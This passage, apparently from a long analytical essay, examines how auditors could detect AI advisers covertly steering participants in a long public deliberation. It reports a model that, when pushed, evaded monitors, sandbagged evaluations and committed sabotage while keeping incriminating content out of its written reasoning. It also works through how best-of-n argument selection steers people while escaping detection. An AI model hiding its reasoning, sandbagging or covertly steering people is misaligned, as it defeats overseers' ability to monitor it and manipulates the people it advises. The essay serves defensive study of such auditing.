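Forty-three of the debaters then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, although the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to about one reply every 92 seconds and to messages roughly as long as a debater's. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Organisers of a long reflection could impose the same limits on advisers, but each adviser would still be as persuasive as a coached champion.

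The AI also had an advantage in a separate experiment with real money, in which participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations was also gone at a follow-up after about four and a half months. They leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, the most important question for a reflection in which people consult the same adviser for years.

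The running example looks realistic given these results. Raising every score by 0.02 requires less than a sixth of the shift these models achieved in one short conversation. The party that reaches only 50 panels needs to move people by 0.2, or 20 points. That is more than the 15.9 points the 2025 study estimated for a single conversation, but the party would have many conversations.

A good result on DeliberationBench is limited evidence of how an adviser would influence the panels. The shifts that Hewitt and colleagues measured were modest compared with those in the 2025 persuasion experiments, but one line in an adviser's instructions could turn a model that passed the benchmark into a far stronger persuader. An auditor would therefore have to test each adviser with the exact instructions and documents it uses in the panels.

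### From similar shifts to legitimate influence

Hewitt and colleagues claim only that, other things being equal, influence is more desirable if it shifts opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll. They acknowledge that an AI may produce the same shifts by different means. People trust deliberative polls partly because the participants who learn most also change most, but one-sided persuasion by AI seems to work through information too. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, participants' sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An auditor therefore could not learn from participants' reports of feeling better informed which kind of influence had moved them.

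The statistical test is also quite forgiving. Let *d* be the average shift on a proposal in the poll, and *a* the average shift after the AI conversations. The two are related by

*a* = α + β*d* + *e*

where α is a push that the AI gives to every proposal, β is the strength of its influence relative to the poll's, and *e* is whatever is peculiar to that proposal. Finding a positive association means finding that β is above zero. An AI that raised support for all 65 proposals by an extra point would show exactly the same association, because that changes only α. An AI that moved people three times as far as the poll might look better still. And if it had a hidden preference about a single proposal, this would appear in one value of *e* among 65 and barely affect the result. An auditor would want α near 0, β near 1 and no large unexplained *e*, especially for X. But nobody can calculate *e*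 for X without first holding a deliberative poll on X.

Even a perfect match with the polls would carry over any fault in them. An advisory committee with differing views prepares the agenda and briefing (Fishkin 2018). This is a sensible safeguard, but Hewitt and colleagues accept that the committee's choices can't be free of bias. Fishkin and Luskin's own criteria require attention for every view "held by significant portions of the population", which leaves out views that hardly anyone holds yet. In ancient Athens, where they trace their method to panels of several hundred citizens chosen by lot who made many key decisions, a briefing that met this criterion in Aristotle's time would probably have omitted the case for abolishing slavery. An adviser that made the case would have moved people away from the reference process, so an auditor relying on the comparison would have flagged it,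 even though a long reflection is meant to catch mistakes like the acceptance of slavery.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may sometimes influence people better than a poll would, for example by giving them information that rightly sways them the other way. They recommend investigating large differences one by one and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company that made the model. A limited AI could do some of this, such as checking whether the adviser's extra information was true and whether the briefing had left it out. But if the adviser gave a familiar moral argument more weight than the briefing did, somebody would have to judge how much weight the argument deserves, which the audit was supposed to avoid.

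Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed within a few years, and they expect that many of the remaining questions will soon need new polls. In a reflection that lasted for generations, the advisers' influence might differ from an old poll's results simply because people had learned something since it was taken.

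These problems suggest that an auditor should treat a large departure from the reference process as a reason to look more closely, but a match as weak evidence of legitimacy. A match is even weaker evidence if developers train advisers to match published poll results. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a training target.

### What certifies the reference process

If the advisers have to be checked against a reference process before we can trust them, the reference process presumably has to be checked against something too. Checking it against another process raises the same question about that process.

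Fishkin and Luskin offer criteria instead. Deliberation should be informed, balanced, conscientious, substantive (people weigh arguments on their merits) and comprehensive. An auditor can check some of this with a knowledge quiz or by comparing the participants with the wider population. Balance is harder to check because whoever writes the briefing on X has to decide how much space to give to doubts about digital consciousness. This is the same dispute about relevance that made the fact list hard to judge.

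Judging the process by its results defeats the purpose. In the Deliberative Democracy Lab's figures for a 2007 poll in Sofia, support for separate Roma neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60 to 69 per cent. Someone who trusts the first change as the product of reflection and dismisses the second as prejudice is using her own views about the Roma to decide when deliberation works.

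The regress can probably stop only at agreement on a procedure. Courts and elections settle disputes because people who disagree about the result accept the procedure beforehand, and a reference process could have authority in the same way. But acceptance varies from place to place. Hewitt and colleagues point out that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American. A deliberative poll on whether to trust deliberative polls would be circular. Participants at one America in One Room event did something similar when they discussed deliberative polling among other democratic reforms, according to an account in Democracy Journal.

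There may be no reference process to agree on for deciding whether humanity should irreversibly become digital. No past assembly has considered that question, and the available polls concern much smaller ones. The evidence that deliberative polls reduce polarisation comes from complex policy issues rather than symbolic disputes about identity, and this question is partly about what people are.

The organisers could hold a new poll on X without AI advisers, but participants would still need a briefing. Briefings normally draw on arguments already prominent among politicians and experts. If AI systems had produced most of the serious arguments about X, including them would bring back the influence that the poll was meant to exclude, but participants would be worse informed without them. Participants also read and talk about the issue for several weeks before the event, and many would now do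 so with a chatbot. A poll largely free of AI influence would have to be held before people had talked to their AI advisers about X, when they would understand it least.

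## Deciding what to record

An auditor can test an adviser with the instructions it used in the panels only if somebody kept those instructions. Organisers can hold another opinion poll later, but they can't recover a conversation that nobody saved or a model that its developer has deleted. They therefore have to decide which *traces* (records of the process) to keep before the deliberation starts, when nobody yet knows what the auditor will suspect.

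Recording everything sounds safest, and storing the records would be much easier than reading them. If each of the 100,000 participants exchanges 10,000 words a week with an adviser, a year of conversations comes to 52 billion words, or roughly 300 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so the auditor would need more than 1,700 full-time readers. In practice AI systems would do most of the reading, but that also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its GPT-6 Astra model mentions the "significant compute cost" of monitoring the model whenever customers have it use tools.

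### Eight kinds of trace

In the table below, a *system prompt* is the standing set of instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it.

| Trace | What it can show | How it could be incomplete or falsified | What collecting it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What advisers and participants wrote, and in what order | Someone could delete or edit messages; talk in person or on other apps is missing | Little storage, a great deal of reading, and participants' privacy |
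| System prompts and their changes | What the operator told the adviser to do, and when | The operator could hand over a clean version; other software could add instructions | Very little, though operators may want to keep prompts secret |
| Model versions and training records | Which panels shared a model, and what its training rewarded; a saved model also lets the auditor rerun conversations | The developer could supply a different version; training data is too large to check by hand | Secure storage, since a thief could run the model; exposure of trade secrets |
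| Written reasoning | Considerations the adviser wrote down before replying | The adviser may leave out what actually affected its reply | Often much more text to store and monitor |
| Unsent drafts | What the adviser could have sent instead | A model may settle on a reply without writing any drafts | With 12 candidates per message, about 12 times the storage |
| Agendas and briefing materials | Which options and facts the organisers offered, and what they cut | Final versions hide earlier choices; informal agreements leave no document | Little, though drafters may be less frank |
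| Private contacts | Which interested parties met organisers, developers or participants | People may not declare meetings | Modest for officials, very intrusive for participants |
| Repeated opinion measurements | When views changed, and in which panels | People may drop out or answer strategically; organisers could slant the questions | Participants' time; repeated questions may also harden opinions |

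Nobody is likely to hold all of these. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), point out that each organisation behind an AI product usually sees only the parts it manages. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the passing complaint leads to a formal report. An auditor with only the chat log would see the complaint and the reply, and would probably blame the language model for the classifier's mistake.

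In the panels, the developer might hold the training records, the organisers might hold the system prompt, and a third company might run the software that retrieves documents. The auditor would need records from all of them and a way to match them up. The simplest way is to label every reply with the model version, prompt version and documents used to produce it.

Organisers can make later tampering easy to detect by publishing a *hash* of each day's records. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. A matching hash proves that the records have not changed since publication, but not that they were complete or accurate then. Participants could also keep their own copies of their conversations, because a discrepancy between the copies would show that somebody had altered one.

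### The prompt behind X's "Explain this post" button

A system prompt is one of the cheapest traces to keep, and it can settle a question that conversation logs cannot. The social network X has a button that asks Grok, a model made by xAI, to explain another user's post. X has published the template for the request, which contains a space for the post's address, some formatting rules and four guidelines for a good answer:

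1. Include only relevant context that is surprising, informative, educational or entertaining.
2. Avoid stating the obvious.
3. Provide "truthful and based insights", challenging mainstream narratives if necessary but remaining objective. ("Based" is slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.)
4. Use scientific studies and other evidence, and be critical of sources.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used the template to audit the feature in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They took 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They put each post into the template and sent it to Grok five times through xAI's developer interface. Every answer contained three claims, 1,170 in total. Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

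When the post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported it and 10 per cent opposed it. When the post was pro-life, more than half of the claims supported it and only 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers defined the *support bias* as

P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

which is zero if Grok backs both kinds of post equally often. They estimated it at 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. A similar measure of how often Grok contradicted each side gave a much smaller bias of 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08), also against the pro-choice posts.

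They then removed one guideline at a time and repeated the test. Including the third guideline raised the support bias by 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28), and no other guideline significantly raised both biases. Without the third guideline, neither bias was statistically significant.

If X had kept the template secret, the researchers could still have pressed the button on the same 78 posts, and they would probably have noticed the bias. But they could not have determined whether it came from Grok's training, the web pages Grok found or X's instructions, and each cause needs a different fix. They also could not have discovered that deleting one guideline removes most of the bias.

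The researchers needed a working copy of the model as well as the template, so that they could change one instruction and see what happened. The third guideline calls for objectivity and doesn't mention abortion, so a careful reader might suspect that it would tilt the answers on some topics, but would struggle to predict which topics or in which direction. Organisers of a long reflection should therefore keep old model versions in a state that an auditor can run.

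The audit tested a reconstruction of the button, so its findings apply to the real one only if X published the template it uses. An operator with something to hide could publish a harmless template and run another. An auditor could check by pressing the live button on some of the same posts and comparing the answers. The posts dated from 2016 and covered a single topic. The audit doesn't establish that anyone at X wanted a pro-life lean, or that Grok's explanations changed anyone's mind, although the paper includes a mathematical model of how such biases might spread.

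The panels also have reason to save what participants wrote before an AI edited it, because the polished versions alone would not show how the AI had changed them. In another experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked models to polish people's posts while keeping their meaning. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts towards support on every topic tested except atheism, where it shifted them towards opposition. Auditors cannot reliably predict these shifts by asking a model for its opinion, because the models spoke favourably of atheism when asked about it but tended to edit posts against it.

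### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If an adviser wrote that a participant was afraid of dying and that it should therefore mention a deathbed, the auditor would have strong evidence of steering. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that no steering took place, because a model may leave out some of what affects its answer.

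Models may also become better at leaving incriminating information out of their written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include such information. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

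OpenAI also reports seeing no evidence of secret messages within ordinary-looking reasoning. The worrying results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. The results mainly show what Astra can do when told to, and don't establish that it hides its reasoning unprompted. That ability is still a serious problem for an audit, because an interested party that secretly instructed an adviser to support X could also instruct it to keep any sign of this out of its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

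A clean record is weaker evidence of honesty when steering advisers reveal their aims less often. Suppose, for illustration, that one adviser in ten is steering and that honest advisers never appear to. If a steering adviser's reasoning reveals the steering 90 per cent of the time, a clean record lowers the probability of steering from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it does so only 30 per cent of the time, a clean record lowers the probability only to about 7 per cent. Reading more transcripts may not help. If all 1,000 advisers are copies of one model that has learned to leave its aim out of its reasoning, a million clean transcripts will all omit it. An adviser that flatters people out of habit may also have no plan to write down.

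This trace could become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model runs information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work without writing anything. They worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique so far that people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Organisers of a long reflection could more simply choose advisers whose reasoning is easier to follow, even if they are less capable.

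### What no log holds

Even a complete and accurate log does not show why a person changed her mind. Stravato Emes (2026) gives an example from social media in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*: a log may record that a platform showed someone a series of videos about body image at 11 p.m., but not whether she was looking for them or the platform was drawing her into something harmful. Similarly, a log might show that a participant received the deathbed appeal on Tuesday and raised her score for X on Wednesday. The appeal may have persuaded her, or she may have changed her score because her father went into hospital that night.

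Stravato Emes recommends brief, frequent self-reports, a method that researchers in clinical psychology and public health already use. These reports would help an auditor date a change of mind and learn what else was happening at the time. They are less reliable as explanations, since people may not know what changed their minds. The auditor could learn more about causes by randomly assigning different advisers to panels, but this would show only an adviser's average effect, not why a particular participant changed their mind.

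Participants would also do much of their talking about X outside the panels, with their families, at religious services and with chatbots on their own phones. Recording all of this would mean monitoring every part of participants' lives. An interested party that knew the panels kept logs could avoid being recorded by approaching people at home.

Some influence happens before the first panel meets. School, religion and years of advertising have already shaped participants' beliefs, and training data has shaped the AI advisers. If a movement had spent a decade filling the web with arguments for X, a model trained on those pages might repeat them, even if its system prompt was neutral and no stage of its training rewarded support for X. Switching to another company's model might not help. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from five families, and suggest that overlapping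 internet data may be the reason.

The auditor could use training records to identify the pages a model learned from, but would still have to separate those the movement planted from those sincere supporters wrote. The auditor would also have to decide how far back to look, because every opinion has a history. Organisers could use a model trained before anyone campaigned for X, but its training data would contain none of the arguments people had discovered since.

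### The cost of being watched

People deliberating about their values need to try out ideas they may later reject. A devout participant might want to ask her adviser whether God exists, but she may not ask if she thinks her congregation could one day read the conversation. Recording would then restrict the freedom of thought it was meant to protect. She might instead ask a chatbot outside the process, in which case the auditor's log would contain only the opinions she was willing to have audited.

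Records can also make it easier to pressure participants. A secret ballot protects voters partly because someone who buys or coerces a vote cannot check how the person voted. A full log of a participant's conversations and scores would remove that protection, because an employer who wanted a particular outcome could demand to see it.

A leak would be even worse, because anyone with the logs and matching opinion scores could see which messages changed which people's opinions. An interested party would need that information to build a better persuader. With the records of 100,000 people over many years, the party could predict the most persuasive reply much more precisely than Hackenburg and colleagues could.

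Organisers could reduce these dangers by encrypting the log of each conversation and dividing the key among several institutions, so that no institution could read a log alone. The institutions would open a log only if other evidence gave them reason to. Participants would still have to trust these institutions, perhaps for generations, and the institutions would miss any steering that left evidence only in the logs.

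Random sampling would let the auditor check panels without first having grounds for suspicion. If it examined 50 of the 1,000 panels, and an interested party had reached 50, the sample would include at least one affected panel about 93 per cent of the time. If the party had reached only five, the chance would fall to about 23 per cent. But moving the 500 people in those five panels by 0.2 would change the overall average by just 0.001, so sampling is most likely to miss manipulation that does little damage. A lottery should choose the panels after the conversations are over, because an adviser that knew which ones the auditor would examine could behave well in those. The auditor would also have to recognise the steering when it examined an affected panel.

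Software could instead analyse all the logs and release only totals, such as how often the advisers in each panel mentioned doubts about digital consciousness, so that no person would have to read the conversations. But the auditor would have to know what to count, and totals can still expose individuals. If a panel had only one devout member, the total number of religious objections would reveal how many she had raised.

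These protections matter less for system prompts, model versions, agendas and records of organisers' meetings with interested parties, which contain little about participants. The audit of X's button used a template and some public posts, without anyone's private conversations. It makes sense to collect full records of the people running the process, and to seal and sample only the records of participants.

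### What European law lets researchers demand

The organisers of a long reflection could write an auditor's access into its rules. Auditors of today's platforms depend on companies' goodwill or the law. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two forms of access.

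Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can demand a platform's public data, in real time where technically possible. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to civic discourse and elections.

To get data that is not public, researchers must belong to a research institution, commit to publishing their results free of charge, and apply through a national regulator. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a request or explain why it won't, though it can extend the deadline. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for internet research, gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of what researchers can request. A platform can ask for changes to a request, but commercial considerations do not automatically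 justify refusal. The regulator may require researchers to work in a secure environment, where they can analyse the data but not take it away. An auditor of the panels could use the same arrangement.

This second form of access began in October 2025 and has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. A day later, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes applying on the day the application portal opened and learning nearly four months later that it had failed on five of seven points, partly because it had not said enough about its independence from commercial interests.

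Researchers have had to fight for access even to public data. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of their requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*), yet anyone who paid X $5,000 a month could get the same data (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one organisation access for research before the Hungarian elections, and confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based. X has since promised free access, but the Commission has disclosed little about how this will work (Samuel, 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*).

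The data may also arrive with gaps. Stravato Emes cites studies in which platforms' research interfaces left out about half of the content users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed.

The law is only beginning to cover AI advisers. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect this to let researchers request data from OpenAI once the obligations start to apply in January 2027. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far the rules cover conversations in which the model doesn't search the web, which are the ones an auditor of advisers would care about most.

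A deliberation with 100,000 participants would fall far below the 45 million threshold. To demand the relevant records, researchers would also have to argue that an AI's slanting of users' posts is a systemic risk, and Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would agree. Their own audit of X's button did not need Article 40, because X had already published the template. Another company could keep its guidelines private, and researchers would then have to request them as internal documents and wait for the regulator's decision.

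## Detecting steering in the advice itself

An auditor with complete records still has to recognise steering in them. Lies and threats are fairly easy to spot, but the adviser in the running example uses true statements and sound rebuttals, chosen because they raise support for X. Whether this can be caught depends partly on how capable the auditor is compared with the adviser. Dai and Christiano argued about this in online comments, and one case they discussed is simple enough to show how much evidence an auditor would need.

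### Dai's asymmetry and Christiano's reply

Dai thinks it is easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to train one to defend them. A developer training a manipulator mainly needs a measure of success, and an obvious one is whether the targets have adopted the values the developer wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply will change someone's mind most, and they needed no theory of manipulation to do it. A developer training a defender would have to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody can state the difference precisely enough to settle the hard cases.

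Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing it. Suppose an attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to manipulate the target most. A defender of equal ability can predict its effect just as well, so it can filter the message or add a warning. If the message would lead the target to a false belief, the defender can explain the mistake. If it is a threat, the defender can help her stick to whatever policy she has on threats.

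Dai described a subtler attack, in which an AI could imitate an ordinary conversation about ethics while choosing every remark to lead the listener to one conclusion. The conversation might contain a philosophical error that neither the listener nor her AI could identify. Dai considered a filter that flags anything a person would be unlikely to say unprompted, but worried that moral progress would then depend on what the filter let through.

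Christiano then described a simple version of this attack, in which the attacker thinks of several things a person might plausibly say and says the one that most favours X. People who heard a random selection of such remarks would reach a conclusion they could endorse, but the attacker's selection always leans towards X, so the errors add up. A defender of equal ability can see that each remark favours X. At first this could be chance, but after several remarks it becomes suspicious.

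Christiano pointed out a gap in his own reply, which is that a run of remarks favouring X might also mean that X is right and honest reasoning leads there. The attacker can tell the difference because it saw the remarks it rejected, while the defender saw only the ones the attacker sent. Christiano thought this problem arises only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the listener and her AI do not, or when people want their AI to defer to a discussion among humans. Both are likely in a long reflection, where people deliberate together because none of them can settle the question alone.

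### Sending the best of four arguments

Suppose that each honest argument about X shifts a participant's score by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. A steering adviser drafts four such arguments, predicts the effect of each, and sends the one most favourable to X. The largest of the four shifts averages about 1.03*s*, so each message pushes her about one standard deviation towards X, even though an honest adviser could have sent any of them.

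Now suppose the auditor knows the honest distribution and predicts effects as well as the adviser does. It can then calculate the fraction *u* of honest arguments that favour X less than a given message does. The message is 4*u*³ times as likely to come from the steering adviser as from an honest one. At the 90th percentile this ratio is about 2.9, which is mild evidence of steering. At the 20th percentile it is about 0.03, which is strong evidence of honesty, because the steering adviser would have sent such a message only if its other three drafts all favoured X even less.

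The auditor multiplies these ratios together as messages arrive, or equivalently adds their logarithms, which it can measure in units called *nats*. If the adviser drafts *n* arguments and sends the best, each message provides on average

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

nats of evidence against it. For four drafts this is ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so an auditor who starts with even odds gets there after about seven messages. If it starts by assuming that one adviser in ten steers, it needs about eleven. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that for language models the formula is an upper limit, so a real auditor might learn more slowly, for example because some of the drafts are identical.

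Clearing an honest adviser takes fewer messages than catching one that steers. By the formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the evidence for honesty is *n* − 1 − ln *n* nats per message, or 1.61 nats for four drafts. About three honest messages are enough for odds of 100 to 1 in the adviser's favour.

The table shows what happens if the adviser writes fewer or more drafts. The last column assumes that successive pushes simply add up.

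| Drafts per message | Average push per message | Evidence per message | Messages to reach 100 to 1 | Total push by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 0.19 nats | 24 | 13*s* |
| 4 | 1.03*s* | 0.64 nats | 7 | 7*s* |
| 12 | 1.63*s* | 1.57 nats | 3 | 5*s* |

Hackenburg and colleagues used roughly twelve drafts, and an auditor in this position would catch an adviser using that many almost at once. Gentle steering takes so much longer to detect that it moves the participant further in total, so an interested party with decades to work would probably choose it. The auditor can respond by pooling conversations. If all 1,000 advisers are copies of one model, one message from each of 24 panels provides as much evidence as 24 messages to one person.

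### When the strength of the honest case is unknown

Seven messages are enough only because the auditor knows that honest arguments have mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. In a long reflection, the auditor would not know this, because people are deliberating partly to find out how strong the honest case for X is.

Suppose the case for X is strong, so that honest arguments shift people by 1.03*s* on average, with a standard deviation of 0.70*s*. The shifts from the steering adviser's messages have the same mean and standard deviation. Their distribution is slightly lopsided, but this gives the auditor only about 0.006 nats of evidence per message, so the auditor would need roughly 750 messages to reach odds of 100 to 1. Even that figure assumes that the shifts from honest arguments are exactly normally distributed.

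If the auditor drops this assumption, it can't distinguish an honest adviser from one that sends the best of four arguments, however many messages it sees. Any pattern of shifts that an honest adviser would produce with one set of honest arguments, a best-of-four adviser would produce exactly with some weaker set. This is the mathematical form of the gap that Christiano noticed.

A listener who knows how the adviser selects its messages can judge them much more accurately. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that when the noise follows a bell curve, evidence selected in a way the listener expects is more accurate than random evidence. In the example, a listener who knew she was getting the best of four could subtract 1.03*s* from each message's effect, and the remainder would vary by only 0.70*s* instead of *s*.

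People don't seem to make this correction reliably. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which one player could select evidence to win another's approval. The players who judged the evidence departed significantly from the theory's predictions, and those who could select it always benefited. Telling participants that their advisers select arguments may therefore protect them less than the theory suggests. An auditor could make the correction for them, but only if it knew the selection rule.

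### Drafts, outside arguments and arguing both sides

Seeing the unsent drafts would close much of the gap. An auditor with all four drafts can rank them by how much each favours X. An honest adviser, which chooses without regard to X, sends the top-ranked draft a quarter of the time, while the steering adviser always sends it. Each top-ranked message therefore multiplies the odds of steering by four, and four in a row raise even odds to 256 to 1. The auditor doesn't need to know how strong the case for X is, because it compares the drafts only with one another. With the drafts, the auditor gains ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per message, so the 3/4 in the earlier formula is the information lost by not seeing them.

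Drafts help less if training has taught the adviser to write arguments for X. All four drafts would then lean towards X, so even one picked at random would too. Finding such a leaning requires tests of the model itself.

An independent sample of arguments would let the auditor estimate the honest distribution. Suppose the auditor collects 20 arguments about X from people with no connection to the adviser, and they shift participants' views by 0 on average. If seven of the adviser's messages average 1.03*s*, the difference is about three times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. But a very able adviser might honestly find better arguments than anyone else, and the auditor would then mistake ability for bias. Like a new deliberative poll, an outside sample has to be free of the adviser's influence.

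Organisers could instead require each adviser to commit in advance to arguing both sides. Let μ be the average effect of an honest argument. The best of four arguments for X shifts the participant by μ + 1.03*s* on average, and the best of four against shifts her by μ − 1.03*s*. The effects of selection cancel, leaving 2μ, which reflects the honest strength of the case. This works even though nobody knows μ, but only if the adviser tries equally hard on both sides. If it writes four drafts for X and two against, selection still pushes her towards X by about 0.47*s* per pair of messages.

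The auditor could count the drafts, but would have more trouble detecting that the adviser had written the ones against X badly. An alternative is to give the two sides to different AIs and reward each only for winning.

### Debate as help for a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement, called *debate*, in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or an AI, decides between them. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a bad argument when the other side points it out. In an audit, one AI could argue that an adviser had selected its messages to favour X, while another defended the messages as a fair response to the evidence.

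Recent experiments suggest that debate helps people somewhat and helps AI judges only sometimes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to choose between true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Among people who read a debate about the statement they were judging, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When people questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, which is closer to how the panels work, accuracy was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after.

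An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is a real improvement, but guessing would achieve 50. The researchers got better results by combining people's judgments in a vote weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate together afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although that fall could be chance. The researchers also ran panels of seven AI judges and instructed some of the judges to start with a false belief. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. An audit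 that uses a panel of AI judges should therefore draw them from several models.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one AI proposes and defends a solution to a coding problem or a logic puzzle, a critic says whether the solution is correct, and a weaker AI judge decides. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models they tested, judges did significantly better with a critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because they approved fewer wrong solutions.

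In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked less themselves when they could read a critic's opinion. One of them worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Where a critic did help, nearly all of the benefit came from its opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

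Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, before relying on a critic, that it outperforms the judge and that the judge will verify its claims. Organisers of a long reflection could do this by secretly instructing some advisers in trial panels to select arguments that favour X, then seeing whether the critic and the auditor catch them. The organisers would know which advisers they had instructed, but they don't know the right answer about X itself. Good results would therefore support using debate to decide whether an adviser selected its arguments to favour X, but not to decide whether the arguments are good.

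### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate also assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

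They illustrate it with a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater picks a cut-off and claims that the number has no prime factors below it and none above it. One of these claims must be false. But the opponent can't reliably say which one without being able to factor the number, and nobody knows how to factor numbers this large in a reasonable time.

A debater can build such arguments with a general method. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

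Suppose an adviser gives a 1,000-step argument that digital people would be conscious, and exactly one step is wrong. A critic who checks 50 steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The judge can't reject the argument just for its length, since an honest argument for a difficult conclusion may be as long. In both cases the judge hears one side claim that the steps are sound and the other claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. The problem is much smaller when the conclusion can survive many wrong steps. If it would fail only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 50 random checks would find a mistake in a failed argument more than 99 per cent of the time.

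Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules that make use of this difference:

1. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and states whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge directly. The prover gains if it was right about the estimator's errors.

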